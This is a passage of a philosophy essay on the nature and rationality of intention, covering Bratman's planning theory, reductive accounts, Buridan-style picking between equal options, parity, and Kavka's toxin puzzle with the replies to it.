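In 1992 Bratman held that intentions provide "framework reasons", which help determine the options a person should consider. The force of these reasons depends on the value of planning in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a dilemma for this view, similar to one about rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that do most good overall. If the value of planning gives a person a reason to carry out each plan, the bootstrapping problem returns. If it doesn't, she has good reason to follow a pattern of thought that is sometimes irrational.

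Bratman later adopted an idea of John Broome's about what exactly rationality requires. There are two ways to formulate means-end coherence:

- Narrow scope: if you intend *E* and believe that this requires intending *M*, then rationality requires you to intend *M*.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend *E* and believe that this requires intending *M*, you intend *M*.

On the narrow formulation, the murderer is under rational pressure to intend to get the poison. On the wide one, he can satisfy the requirement just as well by giving up the murder. This solves the problem about wicked aims but doesn't explain why anyone should care about satisfying the requirement.

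### The charge that the norms are a myth

Raz argues that there is no special kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. People have reasons to do what is worthwhile, and therefore have reasons to do what would make it possible, whether or not the worthwhile thing is one of their ends. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and has no interest in feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food, even though the child's welfare is not one of her ends.

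Raz also denies that failing to take the means to one's ends is a distinctive kind of failure. *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), a blog post, quotes his example of a teacher. If the teacher believes that he ought to care about teaching well but doesn't, he is weak in adopting his ends. If he does care, but never gets round to writing detailed comments on his students' essays, he shows the same weakness at a later stage. Wallace (2005) explains in *Comment on Raz* that Raz does recognise certain virtues of agency, which are dispositions and habits of thought that generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

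Niko Kolodny extended the doubt to coherence in general. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's. On Kolodny's view, which Sergio Tenenbaum also defends in some form, the reasons for having consistent intentions are just reasons for acting in one way or another. So the forgetful man should choose between his sister and his brother if that will help him speak to one of them, and otherwise his inconsistency doesn't matter.

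This is plausible about the forgetful man, but less so about a murderer who intends to poison someone, knows that he must buy the poison today, and stays on the sofa. He has no good reason to buy it, and luckily he doesn't, but he still seems irrational by his own standards. Raz takes such cases seriously, and accepts that a person's ends affect what it is rational for her to do, even though those ends aren't reasons.

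Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, concedes that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why planning norms have force in a particular case. He now adds that they track conditions of self-governance. On his view, a person whose plans conflict isn't fully governing her own conduct, even if the conflict does no harm. This answers the sceptics better than usefulness alone, provided that people have reason to govern themselves.

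If the sceptics are right, reductionists have less to explain. They would still have to account for the person who most wants to go to the library but hasn't decided, because that example doesn't depend on any norm. If Bratman is right, intentions are subject to norms that ordinary desires are not, but intentions could still consist of desires and beliefs. A desire might become subject to demands for consistency once it is ready to produce action, just as a car becomes subject to a speed limit once it is on a public road. A reductionist who argues this way has to explain why being ready to produce action should make a desire subject to these demands, and Sinhababu doesn't try to.

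### Intention as a kind of belief

Other philosophers explain the norms by holding that intention is a kind of belief, or at least involves one. In his early work, David Velleman took an intention to be an expectation that makes itself true. On his view, people want to understand what they are doing, so someone who expects to go to the library has a motive to go. Kieran Setiya identifies an intention with a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate action. Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler take an intention to be a belief reached by practical reasoning. In Audi's and Davis's analyses, by contrast, the belief only represents what a desire will bring about.

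Belief theorists can easily explain why inconsistent intentions are irrational, since they involve inconsistent beliefs. Some of them explain means-end coherence in the same way. If the operator believes that she will catch the morning train, and that she will catch it only if she sets an alarm, she ought to believe that she will set the alarm. But believing this isn't the same as intending to do it. She may also believe that she will catch the train only if she has a short night, and then she should expect a short night but needn't intend to have one. Belief theorists have to explain why she should intend to set the alarm but needn't intend to have a short night.

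The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several other objections. Bratman pointed out that if people want to do whatever they expect to do, someone who expects to trip over a step should have a motive to trip. He also described a man who intends to post some bills on his way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. Belief theorists can reply that intending only makes a person *more* confident that she will act, or that the man intends only to try. The second reply doesn't help much, because if he forgets the bills he won't try to post them.

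These theories deny that the desire in an intention does all the motivating, but they don't all reject reduction in the broad sense. Velleman's early theory arguably still builds intentions out of beliefs and desires, since it uses an expectation, a desire that the expectation come true and a general desire for self-knowledge. Setiya's theory is harder to classify. He needs no new kind of state if ordinary beliefs can motivate action as he describes, but if only a special kind of belief can, a critic may suspect that it is the same as Bratman's distinct attitude.

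Grice thought that any such theory makes deciding a matter of "licensed wishful thinking", because people would form beliefs about their future actions without enough evidence. Velleman and Gilbert Harman replied that a belief can be legitimate if the person knows that forming it will make it true. The operator could use this reply to justify believing that she will take the morning train. But before she chooses, she could also use it to justify believing that she will take the evening one, so it gives her no reason to form one belief rather than the other.

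## What do choices between equally good options show?

Before the operator picks a train, she has no more reason to believe she will take the morning one than the evening one, and no more reason to want to. Yet she easily picks the morning train, and from then on she intends to take it. If her intention consists of desires and beliefs, some desire or belief must have changed when she picked, but it isn't obvious which.

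In the best-known version of this problem, a hungry ass stands midway between two equal bundles of hay and starves because it can't choose. The case is called Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan. Chislenko notes that it doesn't appear in Buridan's writings and probably began as an objection to his view that reason determines the will. More than two centuries earlier, Al-Ghazali had described a man who wants two similar dates and can take only one. He thought it obvious that the man would take one, and concluded that the will can differentiate between similar things.

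Montaigne and Leibniz replied that there is always some slight difference between the options, even if nobody notices it. Spinoza accepted that a man in perfect balance would die. But the problem can arise even when the options aren't identical. If one date is labelled "8371" and the other "8713", the man can tell them apart and still have no reason to prefer either.

### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes the definition that a person *chooses* when differences in her preferences determine what she takes, and *picks* when she takes one option without preferring it to the others. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin.

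In *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, Ulatowski (2021) gives three conditions for a Buridan problem: the person can have only one of the options, prefers neither to the other, and prefers having one of them to having none. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's example, a supermarket shopper rules out the dented cans of tomato soup and the ones she can't reach, and still has several equally good cans to pick from.

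Someone who takes a can off a shelf may not form any intention beforehand about which one to take. But the operator picks a train on Sunday and travels on Wednesday, and in between she sets an alarm and tells her hosts when to expect her. Bratman pointed out in 1987 that people who want to coordinate with someone like her need to know what she intends, as well as what she wants and believes. A colleague who plans to meet her at the station can't work out when to be there just from knowing that she likes both trains equally.

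This bears on theories that treat intention as a kind of belief. It can be rational to do one thing rather than another without a stronger reason to do it, but most philosophers think it can't be rational to believe one thing rather than another without a stronger reason. *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (2017) explains this contrast as a difference between rational intentions and rational actions, not between practical reason and belief. This suggests that it could be rational for the operator to *take* the morning train but not to *intend* to take that train rather than the other. That may be right about the soup, but it is hard to accept in the case of someone who has to set her alarm three days ahead.

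### Bratman's dilemma for Davidson

Davidson held that to intend an action is to make an all-out judgement that it is desirable. In *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, Bratman (1999) argues that this theory faces two serious difficulties. In his example, someone can stop at either of two equally attractive bookshops on the way home, but not both. What does this person judge when judging all-out that stopping at the first is desirable?

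If intending to stop at a shop means judging that stopping there is *better* than the alternatives, he can't intend to stop at either one, because he thinks them equally good. But people in his position decide all the time, while still thinking the other shop would have been just as good.

Or perhaps he judges only that stopping at the first shop is *at least as good* as the alternatives. The same is true of stopping at the second, so if he makes both judgements, he intends to stop at the first and intends to stop at the second. He knows he can't do both, and on Davidson's own view nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible. His two intentions would therefore violate agglomeration. The theory would also be wrong about what he intends, since someone who has decided on the first shop doesn't intend to go to the second. Henden's version of the theory, on which to intend an action is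 to judge it good enough to do, has to avoid the same result, because stopping at either shop is good enough.

Davidson replied that a person who needs to decide will find some further ground for deciding. The man might toss a coin, and his need to choose would then cause him to prefer whichever shop the coin indicated, which would give him the stronger judgement. But the coin indicates a shop only if he has already matched heads to one of them, and he has no more reason to match heads to the first than to the second. Chislenko calls this the matching problem. Tossing a second coin to settle the matching would raise the same problem. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested adopting a policy, such as always taking the first option mentioned, but a policy of taking the last would do as well. At some point the man has to pick an option he has no more reason to pick than another, and if he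 can do that with a policy, he can do it with a bookshop.

Ulatowski defends Davidson on different grounds. An all-out judgement is supposed to take account of all the person's relevant beliefs and desires, and Davidson's theory allows plans to be among them. This is true, but a plan to visit the first shop can favour that shop only after the man has made the plan, and the problem was how he could make it.

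Ulatowski also doubts that Bratman's theory does any better. Colleen plans to buy the bottle of cola in the left-hand row, but arrives to find three rows, not two. Ulatowski argues that if she can simply abandon her plan then, it was useless to make it. This seems hasty, since a plan can be useful on most days and need changing on others. He is right that planning doesn't show the chosen bottle to be the correct one, but Bratman doesn't need to show this, because when two options are equally good, neither is the correct one.

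### Turning off the chosen route

Bratman's other example is a driver who thinks routes 101 and 280 are equally good ways to reach San Francisco. She decides on 101. According to Bratman, it is now rational from her own point of view to take 101 but not 280. The routes may still be equally good to someone who assesses them without considering her plans, until she starts driving towards one of them.

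Once she is on 101, she has an ordinary reason to stay there. If each route takes 50 minutes and crossing between them takes 10, turning off would make her 10 minutes late. A reductionist can explain this by her desire to arrive on time. The fork is the harder case, because she could take either road without losing time.

Suppose she intends to take 101, isn't paying attention, and finds herself on 280. She has made a mistake, although she will arrive at the same time and likes the road just as much. Before she decided, driving onto 280 would not have been a mistake at all. Her ranking of the routes doesn't explain the difference, because it hasn't changed. (In the same way, an assistant that booked the evening train after the operator had picked the morning one would have overridden her decision without giving her anything she ranked lower.)

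If the driver changes her mind at the fork, it is much less clear that she is being irrational. Chislenko thinks that when little depends on it, someone can justifiably switch to 280 just for the fun of switching, and that seems right. Turning off without a reason looks irrational mainly when we imagine that she still intends to take 101, or that she will keep changing her mind and lose time. A person is inconsistent if she acts against an intention she still has, but she can avoid this by giving the intention up.

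### Ties between desires

Bratman's dilemma was about judgements, but it also applies to desires. Suppose the operator's desire to take each train has a strength of 9. Ridge's analysis requires a predominant desire, and a desire that ties with a competitor is by definition not predominant. So on his analysis, she doesn't intend to take the morning train, even after she has set her alarm for it. Audi's analysis has the same consequence if she is aware of both desires and knows they conflict.

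If Ridge required only that no competing desire be *stronger*, both desires would meet that requirement, and she would intend to take both trains if she met his other conditions.

Sinhababu's conditions don't require predominance, so they don't exclude ties by definition. The operator may well meet them after she picks the morning train. But she was equally motivated to choose either train before she picked, so a reductionist still has to explain what changed.

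One answer is that desires are never perfectly balanced for long. Mele, who rejects the reduction, agrees that genuine motivational ties are rare. When the operator's attention falls on the morning train, her desire for it might rise to 9.01, which would be enough to make her pick it. This could well be how people pick, but it is less plausible as an account of the state they are in afterwards. If the strengths of her desires fluctuate, she may want the evening train more by Monday lunchtime. On Ridge's analysis, she would then have stopped intending to take the morning train without ever reconsidering. Experiments in which people navigate towards one of two equal goals provide evidence about how firmly they keep to the one they pick.

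Another answer is that picking produces a new desire, as Davidson thought the coin toss did. Now that she has picked the morning train, she wants to take it because it is the one she picked. Suppose the railway then takes £1 off the evening fare, she can change her ticket for free, and she stops to think about it. If the new desire is worth more than £1 to her, she will keep to the morning train. Many people would happily switch to the cheaper one. They seem to have settled on the morning train without coming to value it more, and they would not have minded if the railway had cancelled it.

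A reductionist who defines desires as dispositions to act could reply that she did acquire a desire, because she became disposed to catch the morning train and not the evening one. The reply is correct on that definition. But when she reconsiders, the new disposition lapses, or at least can lapse, instead of competing with her other desires as desires normally do. Calling the disposition a desire hides this difference, though the difference doesn't show that the disposition requires a new kind of state.

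The most promising reductive answer is that the operator doesn't want to reopen a question that isn't worth her time. By itself, this desire gives her a reason to stop deliberating but doesn't favour either train. But she also remembers that she picked the morning one. If she also wants to follow through on whatever she picked, this belief would lead her to the right platform on Wednesday, even though she doesn't want either train more than the other.

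This answer depends on what she believes happened when she "picked" the morning train. If she believes that she formed an intention to take it, the analysis is circular. The reductionist has to describe the event in other terms, such as her attention coming to rest on the morning train, or her saying "the morning one, then" to herself. Neither description is quite enough, because her attention may have rested on the evening train too, and people say such things while they are still making up their minds. The reductionist has to add that she stopped deliberating after this thought, and it is an open question whether he can explain why she stopped there without mentioning that she had decided.

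### Drifting until an option stands out

Chislenko holds that to intend something is to believe that one ought to do it. He therefore has the same problem as Davidson, since the man with the dates doesn't believe he ought to take the left one. Chislenko's solution is that the man forms a different intention first. The man sees that he ought to take a date and that he can't work out which one by reasoning, so he decides to let himself act without intention for a moment. His hand starts to move towards the left date. That date is now slightly closer and he is already reaching for it, so he comes to believe he ought to take it, and he carries on intentionally.

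Chislenko used to do something similar as a student. He liked to sit by a river to clear his mind but couldn't decide how long to stay, so he resolved to go home when he noticed that he had already got up and started walking. This usually happened after about an hour.

The proposal can also cover decisions about the future. Before the driver reaches the fork, her mind may wander, and she may find she has thought through some of the details of taking route 101. On Chislenko's view, this makes 101 slightly more worth taking. He doesn't think that intentions consist of beliefs and desires, but a reductionist could borrow the idea by saying that she drifts until she *wants* one option slightly more.

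Some people surely do pick in this way, but it is doubtful that everyone who intends one of two equal options has first come to see it as better. The operator could think through both journeys in the same detail, down to which sandwich she would buy, and then settle on the morning train. Chislenko can reply that some other slight difference must have appeared, but he would then be assuming that slight differences are enough to justify a preference, and in some choices they are not.

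### When a small improvement doesn't help

Chislenko discusses one of these choices. During the Second World War, a young man asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. He couldn't see how to weigh the two options at all, which is different from judging them equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some options of this kind stand in a relation she calls parity. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses the example of two careers, one in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose that neither seems better than the other to someone who could do either. Her small-improvement argument, with figures added, runs as follows:

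1. The accounting career, at £50,000 a year, is neither better nor worse than the skydiving career.
2. The same accounting career at £50,500 is better than it is at £50,000.
3. If accounting at £50,000 and skydiving were *equally* good, anything better than the first would be better than the second, so accounting at £50,500 would be better than skydiving.
4. But an extra £500 doesn't make accounting better than skydiving.
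5. The two careers are therefore not equally good.

Accounting is then neither better nor worse than skydiving, and the two aren't equally good. Chang thinks they can still be compared, though some philosophers conclude that they can't. A dismal accounting career is clearly worse than a splendid skydiving one, and a chain of small improvements can turn the dismal career into an ordinary one. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. If none does, the ordinary accounting career is still comparable with skydiving, and the relation between them is parity.

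Whether or not Chang is right about comparability, the small-improvement argument raises a problem for Chislenko's solution. Suppose the young man drifts and finds himself walking towards the railway station, so that joining the Free French would now take him a few minutes less. That saving would make joining the better option if the two had been tied, but not if they are on a par, just as £500 isn't enough to decide between the careers.

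Chislenko answers that someone who can't compare his options has to treat them as if they were tied, much as a game show contestant picks one of three doors. The comparison isn't quite right, because the contestant has no information about the doors and would take the first one if the host put an extra £10 in front of it, whereas an extra £10 would not help Sartre's visitor decide. Chislenko can still say that the visitor ought to follow whichever path he has set out on, because he has to live his life somehow. But the visitor would then believe that he ought to go on because he has started, and not because going on is better than turning back. That belief plays much the same role as Bratman's settled intention.

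Parity is less of a problem for Sinhababu. It is a relation between the values of options, whereas motivational force is supposed to be a psychological quantity, and a person may be more strongly moved toward one option even when they can't say which is better. The young man might simply be more strongly moved to stay, so Sinhababu can explain what the young man does more easily than Davidson or Chislenko can. But Sinhababu still has to explain how the young man could decide in advance and keep to his decision while the strength of his motivation toward each option fluctuates.

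### From A+ to B to A

Parity also allows a sequence of choices that ties do not. Let *A*+ be accounting at £50,500 a year, *A* be accounting at £50,000, and *B* be skydiving. *A*+ is better than *A*, and *B* is on a par with both. Someone who has *A*+ may swap it for *B*, since *B* is not worse than *A*+. Later she may swap *B* for *A*, since *A* is not worse than *B*. Both choices were permissible, but she ends up with *A*, which is the same job as *A*+ for £500 a year less.

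This couldn't happen if she were indifferent at each step. A utility function would have to assign *A*+ the same number as *B*, and *B* the same number as *A*, so *A*+ and *A* would have the same number even though she prefers *A*+ to *A*.

Perhaps her first decision rules out the later swaps. When she settled on *A*+, she came to intend to keep it, and swapping it for *B* goes against that intention. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) denies that intending to do something gives a person a reason to do it, but holds that rationality requires her to act on an intention unless she repudiates it. This keeps her choices consistent when reasons don't determine what she should do. However, Broome holds that she can repudiate an intention without a reason. She can therefore meet his requirement throughout while repudiating her intention to keep *A*+, taking *B*, repudiating her intention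 to keep *B*, and taking *A*.

Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, objects that a requirement this weak can't explain how people resolve such choices by an act of will. Altner proposes instead that a person should reconsider an intention in light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. Someone who settled on *A*+ and has learned nothing new should keep it. A small rise in skydivers' pay wouldn't be a reason to reconsider either, because it wouldn't have made *B* better than *A*+. But in a tie, even the smallest improvement to the other option would have changed the assessment, so the operator should reconsider when the evening fare falls by £1.

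Altner's rule blocks the sequence, but it is too strict. A person who swaps *A*+ for *B* on a whim and stays with *B* for life has lost nothing, and it is hard to see what she did wrong. The rule would also forbid the driver from switching to route 280 for fun.

There is a further reason to doubt that the first intention makes the sequence a mistake. Suppose the woman never decided on *A*+. Her employer assigned her to it, she formed no plan to stay, and she then made the same two swaps. She has still given up £500 a year for nothing. An intention to stay could have prevented the loss if she had kept it, but the swaps are just as foolish without one.

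Broome prefers a different solution to the puzzle. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that the best one treats it as vague which of the two things is better, in the way that it can be vague which of two people is balder. Suppose we make the comparison precise in each of the possible ways:

| Where *B* falls | Swapping *A*+ for *B* | Swapping *B* for *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Better than *A*+ | Gain | Loss |
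| Equal to *A*+ | Neither | Loss |
| Between *A*+ and *A* | Loss | Loss |
| Equal to *A* | Loss | Neither |
| Worse than *A* | Loss | Gain |

Every row contains at least one loss, so she definitely makes a change for the worse somewhere, even though it is vague at which step. On this view, we can fault the sequence by comparing the jobs, without mentioning her intentions, and a reductionist can accept that explanation. The driver who absent-mindedly takes route 280 is harder for the reductionist to explain, because her choice involves no loss.

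## What does the toxin puzzle show?

Although the operator could settle on either of two equally good trains, a case described by the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) in *The Toxin Puzzle* suggests that people cannot intend whatever they like. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get paid. The money will arrive hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind.

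Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of this illness. In thousands of dollars, the possible outcomes are:

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends at midnight to drink | 990 | 1000 |
| She doesn't intend at midnight to drink | −10 | 0 |

The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not drink, but she can't plan on it, because if at midnight she is planning to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. She could give herself a reason to drink by promising a friend that she will, or by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, she mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

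### Why she can't form the intention

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning as a numbered argument. With the figures from the table, it runs roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that. If it is there, she ends up with 990 if she drinks and 1000 if she doesn't. If it isn't, she ends up with −10 or 0.
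2. So she will have no reason to drink, and a reason worth 10 not to.
3. She can see all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So she can't form the intention, and she doesn't get the money.

In the fourth step, Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the person values. If an intention were a command to oneself, or some other inner performance, the woman would only have to perform it at midnight. Kavka thinks that reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. If the billionaire had offered her a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese, she would have had an excellent reason to want that belief, but no evidence for it.

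### Reasons for intending and reasons for acting

The million dollars is a reason for *intending* to drink but not for *drinking*, because she gets it whether or not she drinks. Usually a reason for intending to do something is also a reason for doing it. The operator intends to take a train because it will get her to her meeting, which is also her reason for taking it. The two kinds of reason differ when an intention has effects of its own. Kavka had already discussed this in relation to nuclear deterrence. A government may have a good reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention deters an attack, but no good reason to retaliate once an attack has happened.

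Some philosophers say that the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason for an intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) attributes this diagnosis to Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah. On their view, a person who is deliberating can form an intention to do something only by considering reasons for doing it. The money has no bearing on whether to drink the toxin, but it is still a reason for the woman to *cause* herself to have the intention, which Bratman distinguishes from a reason to intend. If the contract allowed her to hire a hypnotist, she could easily intend to hire one, because hiring him would get her the money.

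Rudy-Hiller objects that people do form intentions for the sake of having them. For example, someone may decide now what to do next week so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with an important task. This isn't a strong objection, because she gets that benefit whichever way she decides. She still chooses what to do by comparing her options.

Ties are more of a problem for the diagnosis. Suppose the billionaire offers the operator £100 if, at midnight on Sunday, she intends to take the evening train, and will pay her whichever train she takes. She ranks the trains equally, so she can settle on the evening one and collect the money. She has equally good reasons for taking either train, and she chooses the evening one because of the £100. So reasons for acting may limit what people can intend, but they don't always determine what people do intend.

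### Is it rational to drink?

In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) agrees that people who take themselves to be rational can't intend to do what they expect to be irrational. He thinks the woman can win the money because it would be rational for her to drink.

His argument begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has been helped, he will gain nothing by helping in return. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, so they both harvest alone. The first farmer would have done better if he could have sincerely assured his neighbour that he would help. He can't, because he knows that when the time comes he will consider only the future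 consequences of helping.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer deliberates in the wrong way. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, including the benefits of the commitments it allows her to make. Someone who has made a commitment should therefore compare keeping it with never having made it. If keeping it is worse, the commitment was foolish and she may drop it. The woman should compare 990 with 0, so she should drink. Gauthier adds that she would gladly spend the night tied to a couch with a tube running from the vial to her mouth if the billionaire would accept that as proof of her intention. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night.

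Edward McClennen gives a similar answer, and *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both. Levy grants Gauthier that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course of action than doing neither, but he denies that every part of a rational course of action must be rational. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. If we judge the drinking the same way, we compare 990 for drinking with 1000 for not drinking, so she shouldn't drink.

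Gauthier would reject this way of judging single actions. But being the kind of person who drinks may be beneficial even if there is no reason to drink once the money is in the bank. The couch example doesn't help him either, because a woman tied to it has no decision to make in the morning. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare make a related criticism of the view that people should rank their options as they did when they formed a resolution. The criticism is that this view leaves a person too little agency when the time comes to act, as if she were a machine locked into her plan.

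Bratman thinks that rational planning doesn't support drinking. The benefits of planning, which Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, sets out again, give a person reason not to keep reopening her plans, but they don't require her to make herself ill for nothing. Bratman's solution, as Rudy-Hiller describes it, combines two principles:

- The linking principle allows a person to form an intention for the sake of the benefits of having it only if she expects that it will be rational to carry it out.
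- The no-regret condition requires that, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have stuck with it and would regret having given it up.

If the woman drinks, she will be ill and no richer than if she had left the vial alone. If she doesn't drink, she will have nothing to regret. Her plan therefore fails the no-regret condition, and since she can foresee this tonight, the linking principle rules out forming the intention. (Bratman also applies the no-regret condition to temptation, where it can favour sticking to the plan.)

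Whether she would regret drinking depends on what she compares. If she compared her 990 with the 0 she would have had without any commitment, she might be glad she drank. Bratman has to say that she should compare 990 with 1000, a comparison Gauthier rejects. Bratman seems to be right, because once the money is in her account, she can no longer bring about the outcome of 0. Whether a decision rule should require people to be resolute is a further question. Gauthier and Bratman still agree that whether she can rationally intend to drink depends on whether she can expect drinking to be rational.

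### Someone who could win

*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes a man called Ted who could win the money without having any reason to drink the toxin. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks every non-fatal liquid toxin that comes near him, so he has drunk some after mistaking them for iced tea and others in his sleep. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he does only if he has a reason to.

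When the billionaire makes him the offer, Ted knows that he will drink the toxin whatever he intends. He can choose only whether to drink it intentionally. He doesn't mind either way, so to get the million dollars he settles on drinking it at 12:01 the next day, stirred into a milk shake. Once he has been paid, he has no reason to drop the intention, because dropping it wouldn't stop him from drinking the toxin.

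Mele compares this to picking between equally good options by tossing a coin. If Ted is possible, the fourth step of Kavka's argument is false as a general claim about intention. Mele offers a different explanation of why ordinary people can't win. Unlike Ted, they are convinced that they won't even try to drink the toxin, and nobody can intend to do something she is convinced she won't even try to do.

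Mele mentions Gilbert Harman's principle that people may keep a belief or an intention unless they have a special reason to give it up. This would justify Ted in keeping his intention after he has been paid, even though he no longer has any reason to have it. It wouldn't justify Kavka's woman in keeping hers, because she can avoid a day's illness by giving it up, which is a special reason to do so. Levy lists Harman among those who have discussed the view that drinking the toxin is rational, but this principle alone doesn't support that view.

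Rudy-Hiller thinks Mele's explanation doesn't go deep enough. The woman can't foresee any motive that would explain her drinking, so she is convinced that she won't try to drink. A motive needn't be a good reason, since people sometimes intend to do things they think are completely unjustified. He proposes that nobody can intend to do something if they believe they will have no motive that could explain their doing it intentionally. He thinks Ted meets this condition because Ted's intention is itself his motive, in place of the usual desire.

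This is plausible about the woman but less so about Ted. Mele points out that if someone asks him why he turned on his computer, and he answers "Because I intended to", he has said it wasn't an accident but hasn't given his reason. Likewise, saying that Ted drinks the toxin because he intends to doesn't give Ted's reason for drinking it.

### Can an intention make an act rational?

The philosopher Howard Sobel described a similar offer with much lower stakes. He will give someone a nickel now if she now intends to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. The nickel is hers whether or not she hands it over. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, thinks that a rational person could earn the nickel. Before she formed the intention, she had no reason to hand over the pencil, and a slight reason not to bother. But rational people don't intend to do irrational things, so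 Mintoff infers that her intention has made it rational to hand over the pencil. He distinguishes four explanations of how it could do this:

- *Reductive*: the intention consists of desires or preferences, perhaps with beliefs, so in coming to have it she acquires an ordinary reason to hand over the pencil.
- *Commitment*: the intention is a reason in its own right, as Mintoff takes Gauthier to hold.
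- *Constraint*: the intention removes the alternatives. Sobel imagines someone who wants to be sure of not answering the door and, instead of handcuffing herself to the stove, does the same sort of thing in her head.
- *Indirection*: the intention leads her to prefer the act. She may value being steadfast, or the intention may lead her to make preparations that she would otherwise waste, as when someone who has decided on a holiday in France pays deposits on hotel rooms.

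Mintoff rejects constraint because a mental restraint that worked like handcuffs would not be an intention. A person in handcuffs may want more than anything to open the door, and can't free herself by reconsidering. He rejects indirection partly because preparations don't always make an act more attractive. If someone accepts $30 in advance to mow a lawn for ten weeks, driving to the house and unloading the mower won't make her any more eager to mow. Valuing steadfastness doesn't solve the problem either, because it could keep her to a plan even when she should switch to a slightly better option. Mintoff sets the reductive explanation aside because of objections he has made elsewhere, and concludes that the commitment explanation deserves a closer look.

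His argument depends on assuming that a rational person could earn the nickel. The offer has the same structure as the billionaire's, and Mintoff accepts that there seems to be no way to intend to drink the toxin while remaining free to change one's mind. If an intention can make it rational to hand over a pencil, it is hard to see why it couldn't make it rational to drink the toxin.

A simpler explanation is that handing over the pencil is too little trouble to be worth reconsidering. If handing it over takes 1 unit of trouble and reconsidering takes 2, someone with sensible habits will hand it over without reconsidering, and she can expect this when she accepts the offer. Reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would save her 10 units. Bratman's account of when to reconsider can therefore explain why the nickel is easier to earn than the million, without treating the intention as a reason.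 But suppose she works out, before taking the nickel, that she would do better to keep the pencil. Reconsidering would then take almost no trouble, and she might find the nickel as hard to earn as the million. The lawn is a poor test because the person who mows it has made an agreement with someone else, which may give her a reason to mow regardless of what she intended.

### What follows for the reduction

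If people could form intentions at will, anyone could win the million dollars. Davidson's theory explains why they can't. On this theory, to intend to drink the toxin is to judge, all-out, that drinking it is desirable, and paying someone to make that judgement doesn't make drinking seem desirable. Kavka mentions Davidson's "Intending" as broadly in line with his own view.

A reductionist can explain it just as well with Sinhababu's formula for motivational force, which multiplies a desire's strength by the change in the probability of satisfying it. The woman's desire for the money has strength 1000, but drinking makes no difference to whether she gets it, so the force in favour of drinking is 1000 × 0 = 0. Her desire to avoid the illness has strength 10, and not drinking raises the probability of avoiding it from 0 to 1, so the force against drinking is 10 × 1 = 10. However much she wants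 the money, she isn't moved to drink, so she doesn't intend to.

The toxin puzzle is therefore no evidence against the reduction. It doesn't clearly support the reduction either. The reduction can explain the puzzle, because desires are also hard to acquire just for the sake of having them, but Bratman can explain it too. On his view, the woman can't treat the question as settled in favour of drinking while she expects to reopen it as soon as she is paid.

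The operator's £100 offer is harder for Davidson and the reductionist to explain. She comes to intend to take the evening train, but the offer doesn't make that train any better and needn't make her want to take it more. The reductionist again has to explain what picking is without mentioning intention. Her judgements and desires about the trains left the choice open, and her decision seems to add something to them. The toxin puzzle suggests that a decision can't do this when a person's judgements and desires clearly favour one option.

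Ted isn't a direct counterexample to the reduction, even though he intends to drink the toxin without apparently wanting to. Sinhababu claims only that *human* intentions consist of desires and beliefs, and human beings, unlike Ted, don't keep every intention that they have no reason to drop. A reductionist who takes desires to be dispositions to act can also say that once Ted has settled on drinking, he is disposed to drink, and so wants to in that thin sense. Ted is a stronger objection to Davidson's claim that people always have a reason for what they do intentionally, which is one of the claims Mele meant him to refute.

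## What do resolutions and weakness of will show?

Once Kavka's billionaire has paid, there is no good reason to drink the toxin. More often, people intend to do something that they will still have good reason to do later, but that they expect not to want to do when the time comes. A woman may decide in the afternoon to work all evening, although she knows that by eight o'clock she will want to do something else. The philosopher Richard Holton calls her intention a *resolution*, because she forms it partly to defeat desires she expects to have later.

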